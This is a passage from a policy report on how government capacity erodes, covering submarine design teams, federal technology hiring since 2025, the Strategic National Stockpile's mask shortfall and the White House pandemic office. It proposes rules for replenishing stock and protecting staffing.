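RAND doubted that even a combination of these activities would preserve skills as well as designing a new submarine would. Both yards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their skill at designing new ones. The model therefore didn't count support staff as mentors for a yard rebuilding its team.

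The alternative was to bring the real work forward. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the study, recommended that the Navy seriously consider starting the design in 2009 and spreading it over 20 years. At Electric Boat, this would cut the cost of surplus staff from $600 million to $50 million and the total cost from $3.5 billion to $2.9 billion. The estimate assumed that a slower project would need no extra hours, which is optimistic. Five more years would add management costs and give the Navy more time to change its requirements, and the design could be out of date before the first submarine went to sea.

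### Options for civilian teams

Few civilian teams can bring forward a 20-year project, but they can look for useful daily work that exercises the emergency skill. This is usually the best option because it also produces something. Its weakness is that staff move to whatever work is funded. At the Navy's Carderock laboratory, engineers charge their time to particular programmes and change programmes when the funding moves. RAND reported that a full submarine design needed 349 people there and that a core of 170 could preserve the knowledge. The core would cost $55 million a year, including its facilities, but ordinary submarine work brought in only about $23 million. The Navy would have to pay the remaining $30 million or so, or the engineers would move to other work.

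Tours of duty bring in specialists for a fixed term, often two years. They attract people with recent skills who would not accept a government career. But a team of 20 on two-year terms has to recruit ten people every year, and if each needs six months to become useful, a quarter of the salary bill pays for learning. The US Digital Corps, a federal scheme for young technologists, offers a starting salary of $86,000 in Washington. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). But as of May 2026 it had not taken in a new class since President Trump's second term began in January 2025, so the graduates were recruited under the previous administration.

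A reserve of former staff is cheaper. Training 40 people for ten days a year at $1,000 per person per day would cost $400,000 plus administration, about as much as employing two full-time specialists at $200,000 each. Raytheon relied on an informal reserve when it called back retired employees to teach its new Stinger workers. The main risk is that the emergency that makes the government need reservists also keeps them busy at their current jobs. Their skills also fade, and the reserve can gain new members only from people leaving a working team.

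Secondment lets a team borrow people from another employer, often with experience that a young team lacks. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring scheme, asks technology companies to lend it managers, who take unpaid leave to join the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the Justice Department approved a plan for them to keep their deferred pay from those companies. Ethics experts worry that these managers may have to make decisions that affect companies in which they have a financial stake. The supply was also small at first, with only three or four managers being onboarded in May 2026.

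### Federal digital staff since 2025

The US Digital Service and 18F were the best-known federal teams of this kind. The Digital Service grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. 18F, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), helped agencies build and buy software. Both teams had useful daily work and could also help when another agency's system was failing.

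Demand for their work had not stopped when the government cut the Digital Service and 18F in 2025, so their decline was not atrophy. In January the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, with a mandate to modernise federal technology and make government more efficient. In February it dismissed about 40 of the original staff, and another 21 resigned together, saying in a joint letter that they would not help to dismantle public services. GSA closed 18F in March. Thomas Shedd, who ran the agency's technology arm, told staff by email that the unit was "non-critical".

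These teams were a small part of a much larger loss. Nextgov/FCW reports a loss of almost 20,000 technology workers, while FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* cites official data showing a loss of more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office. Many ran ordinary computer systems, and the administration wanted a smaller workforce, so it did not intend to replace them all.

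In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, announced the Tech Force, a scheme to recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. In Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the government relied heavily on contractors and had too little talent of its own in AI and modern software. He has also said the scheme differs from earlier ones because agencies hire the staff directly, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). These are reasonable grounds for placing engineers inside departments, but they are not reasons for the government to have lost experienced engineers first.

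| Date | Progress towards 1,000 |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | More than 700 vetted candidates available to agencies |
| May 2026 | 180 to 200 hired, 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 at work |

The November figure comes from Kupor, as reported in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). It equals about 3% of the IT staff loss in OPM's data, but it is a fast start compared with earlier schemes. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 class.

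Hiring was slow at first, partly because personnel offices were unsure which rules applied and weren't used to choosing from a central list. One department's technology chief also complained about the lengthy procedures between hiring people and having them start work. OPM had hoped to fill the whole cohort as early as the end of March. The 500th recruit arrived 20 months after 18F closed.

The government is also paying more for less experience. Tech Force recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000, roughly twice the Digital Corps' starting salary, but a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience usual for their grade. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for vacancies they are qualified to fill. The hiring authority OPM chose for the Tech Force exempts it from that rule, so the government did not give first claim on the jobs to its reserve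 of former staff, many of whom were still looking for work.

This makes mentoring the scheme's weak point. If each experienced person can train three newcomers, 500 recruits need about 170 mentors. Kupor said many recruits would work in teams made up entirely of Tech Force staff, where they would have few veterans to learn from. Recruits who join existing teams should do better if the veterans there have not left.

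The first Tech Force terms end in 2028, and what happens then will determine whether the scheme becomes a lasting capacity. Kupor has said he wants the talent to stay in government long-term, but the scheme does not require it, and partner companies have promised to help its alumni find private-sector jobs. If everyone leaves after two years, the government will have to bring in 500 people every year to keep 1,000 at work. It brought in about that many in the scheme's first eleven months, with strong support from senior leaders.

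### Signs that a team is failing

Besides counting their experienced people, managers should watch for these signs:

- **A vacancy in a role that only one person fills.** Even the minimum core at Carderock had two fields with one post each. A single resignation there would remove the skill, although the core would still be more than 99% staffed.
- **A longer wait for replacements.** The count should run from the day a post falls empty until the new person can work unaided. In May 2026 the Tech Force could report up to 200 hires, but agencies had only ten people at work.
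- **Staff on loan who don't come back.** A loan can keep people in practice if the work uses the same skill. If it doesn't, the submarine yards' experience suggests recalling them within a year.
- **More newcomers than the veterans can train.** The team may be growing on paper while its experienced members spend so much time teaching that they finish less work.
- **A missed intake.** In a scheme with two-year terms, the gap becomes visible only when the last class leaves, and by then there may be nobody left to train the next one.

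## Replacing used and expired stock in the Strategic National Stockpile

A stockpile of medicines runs down more predictably than a team of specialists, because most of the stock has an expiry date. Even so, the United States let important supplies run low in its Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs, vaccines, antidotes and equipment for health emergencies. The stockpile had few masks when Covid arrived in 2020 because the government had sent out tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced them.

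Congress first funded the reserve in 1998, with $51 million for drugs and vaccines, and HHS set it up the next year to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), a 2002 law gave the stockpile its present name and extended its purpose to other public health emergencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran it for most of the time until October 2018, when HHS moved it to its preparedness office, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

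### How officials choose the stock

The Department of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents threaten national security, and HHS works out which products would protect people from them. An interagency group of experts then recommends what the stockpile should hold and how much. According to GAO, for purchases in fiscal 2015 to 2019, experts scored each product on how critical it was, how many threats it could address, how well it worked, how easy it was to maintain in the stockpile and how easy it was to use. None of these criteria directly measures whether shops and wholesalers could still supply the product in an emergency.

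Replacing stock is slow because it follows the federal budget cycle. The 2016 review covered the stock held that March, and its recommendations guided purchases for fiscal 2019. HHS then reorganised the expert group and skipped the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019. Officials told GAO that nobody in the office was responsible for completing them. For fiscal 2020 to 2022, managers bought stock based on the 2016 recommendations and instructions from the head of the office.

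Recommendations about what the stockpile should hold do not come with funding to buy it. GAO found that the stockpile held most of the recommended types of product but often not the recommended quantities, which officials attributed to tight budgets.

### What upkeep costs

If a stock of drugs costs $100 million and lasts five years, replacing it costs an average of $20 million a year. The cheapest way to reduce that bill is to show that the drugs last longer than the label indicates. Under the federal Shelf-Life Extension Program, the government tests the potency of stored products and may extend their expiry dates if the results are good. Two extra years would cut the average cost in this example to about $14 million a year. FDA has also granted extensions outside the program, including for some antivirals in 2022 and amoxicillin capsules in 2024, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates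 for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

Extending a batch's expiry date postpones the replacement cost but does not remove it. If several large batches reach their new expiry dates together, the government may have to replace them all in one year. Extensions also reduce orders, which can hurt a manufacturer with no other customer because production may fall below the line's minimum sustaining rate.

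Rotation avoids waste by using stock before it expires. A reserve of 50 million masks with a five-year life could send 10 million a year to hospitals and buy 10 million new ones. The hospitals would have to accept the stockpile's brand and pay close to the normal price. Rotation can work for masks and common antibiotics, but hospitals have almost no routine use for an anthrax antitoxin.

The government can also pay a supplier to hold the reserve. The supplier keeps an agreed quantity in its own warehouse, sells the oldest items to its regular customers and replaces them with new ones. The government then needs to inspect the warehouse, because a supplier can save money by letting the reserve shrink.

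Products that only the government buys have to sit in storage until they expire. BARDA, the HHS office that paid for the vaccine plants, often buys the first supply of such a product through the Project BioShield fund. After FDA approves the product, the stockpile's yearly budget may have to cover the replacements. Each newly approved product can therefore add to the holding cost for as long as the government keeps it.

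ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates what the stockpile needs for replacing products that BARDA first bought:

| Product | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyfendus, an anthrax vaccine | $30m | $30m |
| Anthim, an anthrax antitoxin | $30m | $112.5m |
| Leukine, for radiation injury | $30m | $191.5m |
| Jynneos, a smallpox and mpox vaccine | None | $120m |
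| All products on the list | $141.5m | $783.6m |

The $30 million a year for Cyfendus is a reduced estimate. ASPR scaled back its earlier figures for this vaccine and three other products because the full requirement did not match past budgets or existing manufacturing levels. The table adds up to $2.8 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029, but the text gives $854 million for replacing products and taking on new ones, which matches neither the total nor any single year.

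### How the masks ran out

During the 2009 pandemic, the stockpile sent out more than 85 million N95 masks and nearly 20 million other pieces of protective equipment, its largest deployment up to then. HHS used up its emergency flu money and then tried to refill the stockpile through the regular budget. ProPublica reports that the department asked for $655 million for fiscal 2012, about 10% more than the year before. The House proposed $522.5 million and the Senate $561 million, and Congress settled on $534 million, about 10% less than the previous year's budget.

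The dispute took place during a wider fight over federal debt. Republicans had won the House in 2010 and refused to raise the legal limit on government borrowing without spending cuts. The resulting Budget Control Act of 2011 limited federal spending and required a bipartisan committee to find further savings, with automatic cuts to follow if it failed. The committee failed, and CDC faced a 5% cut.

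The automatic cuts alone explain little of the stockpile's lost funding. Five per cent of $534 million is about $27 million, much less than the $121 million that Congress had already refused. The Act also affected how much HHS was willing to request. For fiscal 2013 the department asked for only $486 million, saying that the fiscal climate required it to scale back. Congress provided $522 million, by GAO's figures. ProPublica calculates that the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of the Obama administration if Congress had kept funding at the 2010 level.

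Emergency money did not close the gap. Congress approved billions of dollars for the Ebola outbreak in 2014, but only $165 million went to the CDC preparedness programmes that included the stockpile. The regular budget grew again after 2013, but the stockpile still lacked the masks in fiscal 2020. The budget had reached $705 million by then, which was more than HHS had requested in 2011 but roughly equal to the 2010 budget after inflation.

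Reports of how many masks remained often mix different products. Snopes' *Was Obama Responsible for N95 Masks Shortage?* (2020) gives the breakdown that Health Secretary Alex Azar provided to Congress in February 2020. The later figure comes from Wyoming Public Media (2020).

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 12 million | N95 masks, without those that might have expired |
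| February 2020 | 17 million | The same N95s plus 5 million that might have expired |
| February 2020 | 30 million | Surgical masks, which are looser and filter less well |
| Late November 2020 | 142 million | N95 masks, after emergency buying |

A figure of about 40 million has also circulated. Its origin is unclear, but it may combine the 12 million N95s with 30 million surgical masks. The best figure to compare with what the stockpile sent out in 2009 is 12 million, or 17 million if hospitals would accept expired masks.

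In March 2020 Congress added $17 billion for the stockpile, about 24 times its regular yearly budget. HHS later planned to spend $13.9 billion of its Covid money on the stockpile and had committed about $10.5 billion by February 2022, according to GAO. Buying earlier would not have avoided most of that spending, because the pandemic required far more supplies than the stockpile had ever held.

### Whether leaving out the masks was reasonable

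Experts told ProPublica that managers short of money tended to favour drugs from small companies that had no other buyer. Masks were widely available in normal times, so they seemed less urgent. When a House subcommittee chairman asked how the lower budget request for 2013 would not harm preparedness, Kathleen Sebelius, then the health secretary, said CDC would give priority to replacing expiring products such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments.

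There was a good argument for prioritizing anthrax antitoxin over masks. If the government stops buying the antitoxin, the manufacturer may stop making it, and restarting could take years. A mask maker will stay in business without federal orders because it sells to hospitals and building firms. The anthrax threat was also real, since terrorists had sent anthrax through the post in 2001.

But a manufacturer's survival does not guarantee that its product will be available in an emergency. In a pandemic, every hospital wants more masks at the same time, and so do other countries. An anthrax attack in one city would not have the same effect on the world's supply of bandages. Whether the government should rely on the market for a product depends on whether the event that makes the government need it will also make everyone else need it, as a pandemic does with masks.

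Officials had enough information to foresee that the stockpile could not meet demand in 2020. In a CDC-funded report in 2010, the association of state health officials urged the government to replenish its N95s. In 2015, government scientists estimated that a severe flu outbreak would require at least 1.7 billion N95s. HHS OIG also attributes the shortfall partly to reliance on foreign manufacturers and just-in-time deliveries, neither of which was new.

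A partial refill would have been cheap. At the 50 cents a mask in California's 2006 plan, replacing 85 million masks would have cost about $43 million, or 8% of the stockpile's 2012 budget. At a dollar each, it would have taken 16%. Buying the full 1.7 billion at 50 cents each would have cost $850 million, slightly more than the stockpile's largest regular appropriation between 2013 and 2022.

Suppose the stockpile had replaced 85 million masks every five years, at $8.5 million a year, and that storage and handling had raised the cost to $25 million a year. With a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic, as in the California example, the masks would have been worth holding if they prevented at least $625 million of harm in each pandemic, or about 63 deaths valued at $10 million each. That seems likely, because the masks could have protected nurses while factories expanded. But 85 million is only 5%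 of the estimated need, so they would have given the country some weeks at most.

It was therefore reasonable to prioritize drugs that had no other buyer, but not to leave the mask stock almost unfilled for a decade. Replacing the anthrax vaccine alone costs as much each year as 60 million masks at 50 cents each.

### Who was responsible

Congress made the problem worse in 2012, when it refused the increase HHS wanted to refill the stockpile. The $321 million the stockpile lost under Obama would have paid for the missing masks about seven times over, but managers might not have spent the money on masks. According to GAO, HHS committed nearly $5 billion of regular funding to medical products for the stockpile from fiscal 2015 to 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. Replacing the masks would have cost about 1% to 2% of that.

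The Obama administration shares the blame because it reduced its own request for 2013 and did not make the masks a priority. The Trump administration then had three years to correct this before Covid. Each year, Congress gave the stockpile more than the White House requested, but the reviews that might have drawn attention to the gap were not held. In February 2020, with the virus already spreading, the White House proposed no increase for the following year.

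GAO's longer record also makes it difficult to blame Congress alone, because in most years between 2009 and 2022 Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration requested. But the requests may already have reflected what officials thought Congress would accept, as the 2013 request clearly did, so Congress may still be partly responsible.

The method of choosing stock probably did the most damage to the mask supply. It ranked products without accounting for what the market would do in an emergency, and no rule required anyone to replace what the stockpile had sent out. GAO also recommended that HHS consider products equally whether or not BARDA had paid to develop them. BARDA had not paid to develop masks, and no specialised mask maker depended on federal orders. More money would have helped, but under the same rules much of it would probably have gone to the same drugs.

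### The stockpile in late 2026

Emergency buying greatly changed the stockpile's inventory. In fiscal 2020 and 2021, HHS committed $6.1 billion of Covid money to stockpile supplies, mostly ventilators and protective equipment. HHS OIG's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements* examined ten contracts, worth nearly $2.9 billion, for about 198,000 ventilators, or about $14,600 each before any maintenance.

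The stockpile's inventory was worth $11.9 billion by fiscal 2025, and its annual programme budget, excluding salaries, is $938 million. If ASPR spent that entire budget on replacements, with nothing for storage or new products, it would take about 13 years to renew the inventory. Many drugs and masks expire sooner than that, though some equipment lasts long enough.

ASPR has started to reduce the pandemic stock. In fiscal 2025 it closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and one that had stored ultra-cold products, which it expected to free $48 million for other work in fiscal 2026. The saving shows that storage can cost as much as the masks themselves. Closing the warehouses may be sensible if the goods had expired, and N95s bought in 2020 with a typical five-year life would have expired around then, but closing a warehouse does not replace them.

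In 2025, it also retired two ways of delivering help quickly. One was the Federal Medical Station, a kit for a temporary hospital, which ASPR is now offering to states. The other was the "push package", a set of containers of mixed supplies that the stockpile could send within 12 hours.

Requests and appropriations have continued to diverge:

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Congress's decision |
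|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $655m | $534m |
| 2013 | $486m | $522m |
| 2026 | $750m | $1,000m |
| 2027 | $1,000m, including about $62m for salaries in another account | No full-year law by the end of November 2026 |

ASPR's multiyear budget estimates that the stockpile needs $2.05 billion in fiscal 2027, twice the request, and $2.32 billion in 2029. Staff did not weigh these estimates against other uses of the money, and the agency would benefit from a larger budget. But the estimates cover only current stock and new products from BARDA, not the cost of reaching all the recommended quantities. ASPR already planned in 2024 to replace smallpox products that the stockpile sent out during the 2022 mpox outbreak, and the 2026 plan still lists replacing the vaccine doses as a task.

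The stockpile is also returning to something like its old division of labour with the states. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a stockpile focused on specialised products, many of which are hard to buy commercially, while states and localities build stocks for their own risks. Local officials may know better what their hospitals need, but states face the same budget pressures in quiet years, as California's experience showed, and the 2027 request would abolish the federal Hospital Preparedness Program. If states do not buy masks, the country will again depend on the market for them.

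Auditors have seen some improvement in how the stockpile is managed. HHS has carried out all three of GAO's 2022 recommendations, and it now uses its reviews to show Congress how far the stock falls short and what the available money can buy. In a 2024 study, GAO found that the main guidance for states had not changed since 2014, and ASPR has since adopted a procedure for reviewing such documents at least every two years. But in April 2026, the tracking page for the HHS inspector general's audit, *Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively*, still listed all six recommendations as open, including one to reduce the risk of relying on foreign suppliers.

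### A rule for replacing stock

A replenishment rule should make replacement the default, so that someone has to take responsibility for leaving a shelf empty. Each product needs a minimum quantity, and the rule could work as follows:

| Event | Who must act | Deadline | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock approaches expiry | The stockpile's director orders replacements | Expiry date, minus delivery time and a six-month margin | A part of the yearly budget that ASPR may use only for replacements |
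| A release takes stock below its minimum | The director signs a replacement contract | 90 days after the release | A reserve fund, which the next emergency supplemental repays |
| BARDA plans to buy a new product | BARDA and the director agree on its yearly replacement cost | Before the first purchase | An increase in the stockpile's yearly request |
| Officials decide not to replace something | The head of ASPR approves a lower minimum and tells Congress why | Before the order deadline | None |

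Planning to replace a drug may have to start in the year it arrives. Suppose a drug arrives in September 2025, lasts five years and takes 18 months to reorder. With a six-month margin, the director must order the replacement by September 2028, in fiscal 2028. Since reviews guide purchases three years ahead, the drug has to appear in the 2025 review.

The budget cycle is also too slow for refilling after an emergency. Under a three-year cycle, regular funding to replace stock released in 2009 would not arrive until fiscal 2012, when Congress may have lost interest. A reserve fund would let the director sign a contract immediately. Delivery could wait until the emergency eases, so the government does not outbid hospitals for scarce masks. Replacing the masks released in 2009 would have required a fund of about $43 million to $85 million. Its money should not expire at the end of a year, an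 arrangement Congress already makes for $280 million of BARDA's pandemic flu work.

Congress could still refuse to fund the rule, but the missing stock would then result from a recorded cut rather than a gradual decline that officials discover in the next pandemic.

Late paperwork is an early sign that such a rule is failing. The law requires an updated multiyear budget by 15 March each year, but none appeared between March 2024 and July 2026. Two other warning signs are a growing share of stock with extended expiry dates and no money in the budget to replace it, and a release that has no replacement contract after 90 days.

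Managers should also be wary of performance measures that can look good while stock runs down. In fiscal 2025 the stockpile reported 99.98% inventory accuracy, but this shows only that its records matched its stock, not that it held enough. It also reported training 29,354 people, but 25,626 of that total were views of online videos about the Federal Medical Stations it was retiring. A more useful measure would be the share of products at or above their minimum stock level, counting only stock that is in date or has a valid extension.

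## Keeping a pandemic coordinating office in the White House

A coordinating office can lose its rank, its staff or its access to the president, even though it has no stock to replace. The White House has opened and closed a pandemic coordinating office several times since 1998, and people still disagree about whether it closed one in 2018.

### What the office does

In the autumn of 2014, as Ebola spread in West Africa, the United States had no settled policy on screening travellers from the region, and several governors ordered returning medical workers into quarantine. Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* (2020), by a critic of the 2018 reorganisation, describes how a solution needed agreement from several bodies. The aviation regulator had to deal with the airlines, Homeland Security could trace where passengers had started their journeys, CDC planned the health checks, and local health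 departments had to monitor people for 21 days. None of them could give orders to the others. Ron Klain, whom President Obama appointed in October to coordinate the response, got them to agree on a plan to send all these travellers through five airports, and the states accepted it.

A standing office is meant to do this work without waiting for a president to appoint someone mid-crisis. It can call agencies together, mediate their disputes, and take unresolved questions to the president. HHS has no authority over Homeland Security or the airlines' regulator. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation has argued that the White House plays only a minor part in a pandemic because HHS takes the lead, which may be true of operations.

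The office would cost about $6 million a year if it employed 25 people at $250,000 each, including overheads. That is less than 1% of the stockpile's programme budget. With a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic, as in the California example, and each death valued at $10 million, the office would pay for itself if it prevented an average of 16 deaths per pandemic. A 1.6% chance of saving 1,000 lives in each pandemic would meet that average.

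The scarcer resource is senior officials' attention. Beth Cameron, who ran the office under Obama, explained the problem in an interview for *How Trump Gutted Obama's Pandemic-Preparedness Systems* (Tracy, 2020). A senior director, the head of a unit on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, may have only a couple of minutes to speak at the national security adviser's regular meeting. One who covers pandemics, nuclear security and North Korea will talk about whichever is most urgent that day. A separate office gives pandemics a few minutes of their own, which other units could also use.

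The office is also easy to dissolve. NSC staff come mainly on loan from other agencies, and the national security adviser can reorganize them without a vote in Congress. The tank plant in Lima had the support of 173 House members, but no member's district depends on a White House directorate for jobs.

### The cycle since 1998

| Date | What happened | Known staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | President Clinton's NSC staff includes a health security post | Kenneth Bernard holds it |
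| 2001 | The Bush administration abolishes the post | – |
| 2002 | The Bush administration reopens it after the September 11 and anthrax attacks | – |
| 2009 | The Obama administration closes the health security office | – |
| 2016 | The Obama administration creates the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense after Ebola | Cameron leads a team |
| May 2018 | The Trump administration merges the directorate into a larger unit | The head leaves and at least three posts move |
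| January 2021 | President Biden restores the directorate | Cameron returns to lead it |
| December 2022 | Congress creates the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opens in 2023 | 15 to more than 20 at its height |
| January to June 2025 | The second Trump administration lets the new office empty | Six, then none |
| July 2026 | The administration appoints a new head | One, plus one specialist at the NSC |

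The earlier dates come from Bernard's account in *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020), a FactCheck.org article. Cameron dates the start of the Obama directorate to 2016, while a Reuters fact check, summarised in KFF's *Reuters Examines Changes To CDC, NSC Epidemiology, Pandemic Response Staff*, dates it to 2015. PolitiFact covers Biden's move to restore the directorate on his first day in office.

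Every reopening followed an attack or an outbreak, and every closure followed a change of leadership. The 2001, 2009 and 2025 closures came in the first year of a presidential term, and the 2018 closure came a month after a new national security adviser arrived. Presidents of both parties closed the office. On these dates, each version lasted about four years on average, and the White House had no separate pandemic office for about 12 of the 28 years.

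The office is therefore most at risk when a new president takes over, and the Obama team prepared for the handover. Cameron was a civil servant, so she could stay until March 2017 and brief her new superiors. Susan Rice, the outgoing national security adviser, pushed to make a pandemic one of three topics in an exercise with the incoming administration. Cameron recalls that Tom Bossert, the new homeland security adviser, took it seriously. But Bossert left 15 months later, and the White House lost what he had learned from the exercise.

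### Who left and who stayed in 2018

John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018, and Bossert resigned the next day. In May, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had succeeded Cameron, left the NSC. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, two members of his team joined the unit for weapons of mass destruction, and another official's post moved to a unit for international organisations. Bolton merged Ziemer's directorate with two others, covering arms control and terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. Tim Morrison ran the merged unit from July.

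Few people outside Washington paid attention to the directorate's closure until Covid arrived. In March 2020, Cameron argued in The Washington Post that it had left the country less prepared (*I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*, 2020). Morrison replied three days later in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020). Bolton also called the criticism false, saying that global health had remained a top priority for the NSC.

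Morrison told Lucas (2020), in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump 'Eliminated' White House Pandemic Office*, that nobody had lost a position, and he is largely right. Even *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS that condemned the change, noted that Ziemer's team members were still in the White House. The claim that Trump fired the whole pandemic team is wrong.

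The exception was Ziemer, who moved to the US foreign aid agency and was not replaced. An NSC spokesman said he left on good terms, but a person familiar with the reorganisation told the Post that he had tried and failed to keep his team together. The NSC later said it had eliminated no "director-level positions". This can be true even though Ziemer's senior director post disappeared, because directors rank below senior directors at the NSC.

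Morrison also has a good case that the work continued. In May 2018 the national biodefence strategy was already nine months late, and CSIS worried about its fate. The administration published it later that year, and Morrison credits his staff with drafting it, along with an order on modernising flu vaccines. Bossert had helped develop the strategy before he left, so the combined unit may have been completing earlier work when it finished the strategy.

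His claim that the merger removed layers from the reporting chain is weaker. Cameron's team had reported to a senior response coordinator and to both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. After the merger, the most senior person working only on biological threats was a director, one rank lower than before. Morrison could represent that person at senior meetings, but he was also responsible for nuclear and chemical weapons.

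The post of homeland security adviser also lost rank. Tracy reports that Bossert had been an assistant to the president, the highest grade in the White House, but that his successors were deputy assistants who could not convene the cabinet. One of them met Bolton's successor only once, according to a former official. This demotion got less attention than the merger but may have done more damage, because a small pandemic team needs someone senior enough to summon cabinet secretaries.

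The 2018 change therefore absorbed the office. Almost all the staff remained, but pandemic preparedness lost its dedicated senior official and a powerful patron. A count of posts alone would not have shown this loss.

### Whether it changed the response to Covid

No public evidence shows that the merger altered a particular decision in 2020. Cameron wrote that the full impact was impossible to assess, but she thought the closure had clearly contributed to a sluggish response. She mainly argued that the country lost time because the White House had no clear structure to lead the response when the virus emerged.

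This was more than hindsight, because CSIS had recommended restoring the directorate in November 2019, before anyone knew about Covid. But Cameron had also described her office as a smoke alarm, and that early-warning work seems to have survived. Tracy reports that national security officials in the White House were following the virus in December 2019 and January 2020. A former Trump administration official told her that the administration lacked an overall strategy in February, and that setting one was the president's job. A dedicated senior director could have pressed for a strategy, but adopting one would still have depended on the president.

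The White House was also quicker to set up a coordinating body in 2020 than in 2014. Trump announced his coronavirus task force on 29 January, within weeks of the first reports, while Obama appointed Klain about seven months after the first reported Ebola cases in Guinea. The comparison favours Trump, because Covid spread much faster and left less time to organise. Even so, it suggests that the lack of a formal structure explains only part of the slow response in 2020, which continued after the task force was set up.

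Bolton pointed to the Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018 and 2019 as proof that the merged unit worked. But as Just Security's article points out, that outbreak posed no real threat inside the United States, so it did not test whether the unit could coordinate a domestic response. Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told Congress that he would not necessarily call the change a mistake, but that it would be nice if the office were still there.

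Dated records could narrow the uncertainty by showing, for example, that Morrison's successor did not pass on a warning, or that agencies waited two weeks for someone to settle a dispute about tests. Until such records appear, the merger could plausibly have delayed the response by anything from zero to several weeks. That possibility is enough to justify keeping the office, given how little it costs, but not to attribute a particular number of deaths to the merger.

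### A legal office with nobody in it

Congress tried to end this cycle in December 2022 by again giving pandemics a dedicated senior official. The U.S. Code section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* sets up a separate office in the Executive Office of the President. Its director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and a member of the NSC. The director must convene agency heads when appropriate, lead a working group that meets regularly, and oversee federal exercises.

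The office took over the White House's Covid and mpox teams, HSToday reports. Its first director, retired Major General Paul Friedrichs, also led the NSC directorate. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office's staff peaked at 15 in 2024, while one of its former leaders, writing in Think Global Health, gives a figure of more than 20. Some counts may include staff on loan.

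The second Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff. By March 2025 all but one had left or were about to leave, and CNN's Brenda Goodman reported that it was unclear who the remaining person answered to. By the end of June the office was empty. The National Security Council still had a small biosecurity team under Gerald Parker, but its staff gradually left and he resigned in July.

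In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Congo and several outbreaks at home, the administration put Sara Brenner, an official on loan from HHS, in charge of the office. It also returned Rachel Idowu, an experienced epidemiologist, to the NSC. Former officials who spoke to NOTUS praised both women but thought two people were far too few. The White House replied that three of its councils were sharing the work. KFF's tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, still listed Brenner as director in November.

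The law allowed most of this. It lets the director appoint up to 25 employees but sets no minimum. It also sets no budget and no deadline for the president to fill a vacancy. A body can in fact remain in law without any money, as the Office of Technology Assessment shows. The office's duties continue when it is empty, but the law provides no penalty for neglecting them. One of those duties is a report to Congress every two years. The second was due in late June 2026, and the director's post was vacant that month, according to KFF.

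There is some evidence that the gap delayed policy work. A 2025 executive order gave the White House science office up to 180 days to issue new rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. More than a year later, it had not issued them, and an anonymous former official blamed staff turnover at the NSC and the science office. That is only one person's account, but it is plausible because such rules require slow negotiation between agencies, which needs people who stay. As with the factories, written instructions were easier to keep than experienced staff, who passed the office's outbreak guide to the NSC before they left.

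Moving the work back to the NSC is defensible in itself. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) argues that a separate office divided pandemic planning from the rest of biodefence, and it warns against treating every reorganisation as a decline. But it reports that the number of White House staff working on biological security fell from as many as 30 at the end of Biden's term to, at times, no one full-time.

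### Protecting rank and staff

A stronger law would set a minimum staff size as well as a maximum. It could require, for example, eight career civil servants, an acting head within 30 days of a vacancy, and a notice to Congress whenever staffing falls below the minimum. Career staff matter most because they can stay through a change of president, as Cameron did. Such rules would reveal neglect sooner, though a president could still obey them and ignore the office's advice.

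A merger can be useful, but it needs different safeguards. Before it happens, somebody should write down who will be the most senior person working full-time on pandemics, whom that person will report to, and who can summon agency heads. If any of these arrangements is weaker than before, the merger reduces capacity even if every employee stays. The merged unit could limit the loss by giving a named deputy a regular place at the national security adviser's meetings.

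Outsiders can check some of this themselves:

| What to check | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A named head | Official pages and public trackers | In May 2025 KFF listed Parker as the office's director, but Think Global Health says that appointment never took effect |
| Filled posts | Questions from Congress about full-time staff, with people on loan counted separately | A full team may have lost its senior official, as in 2018 |
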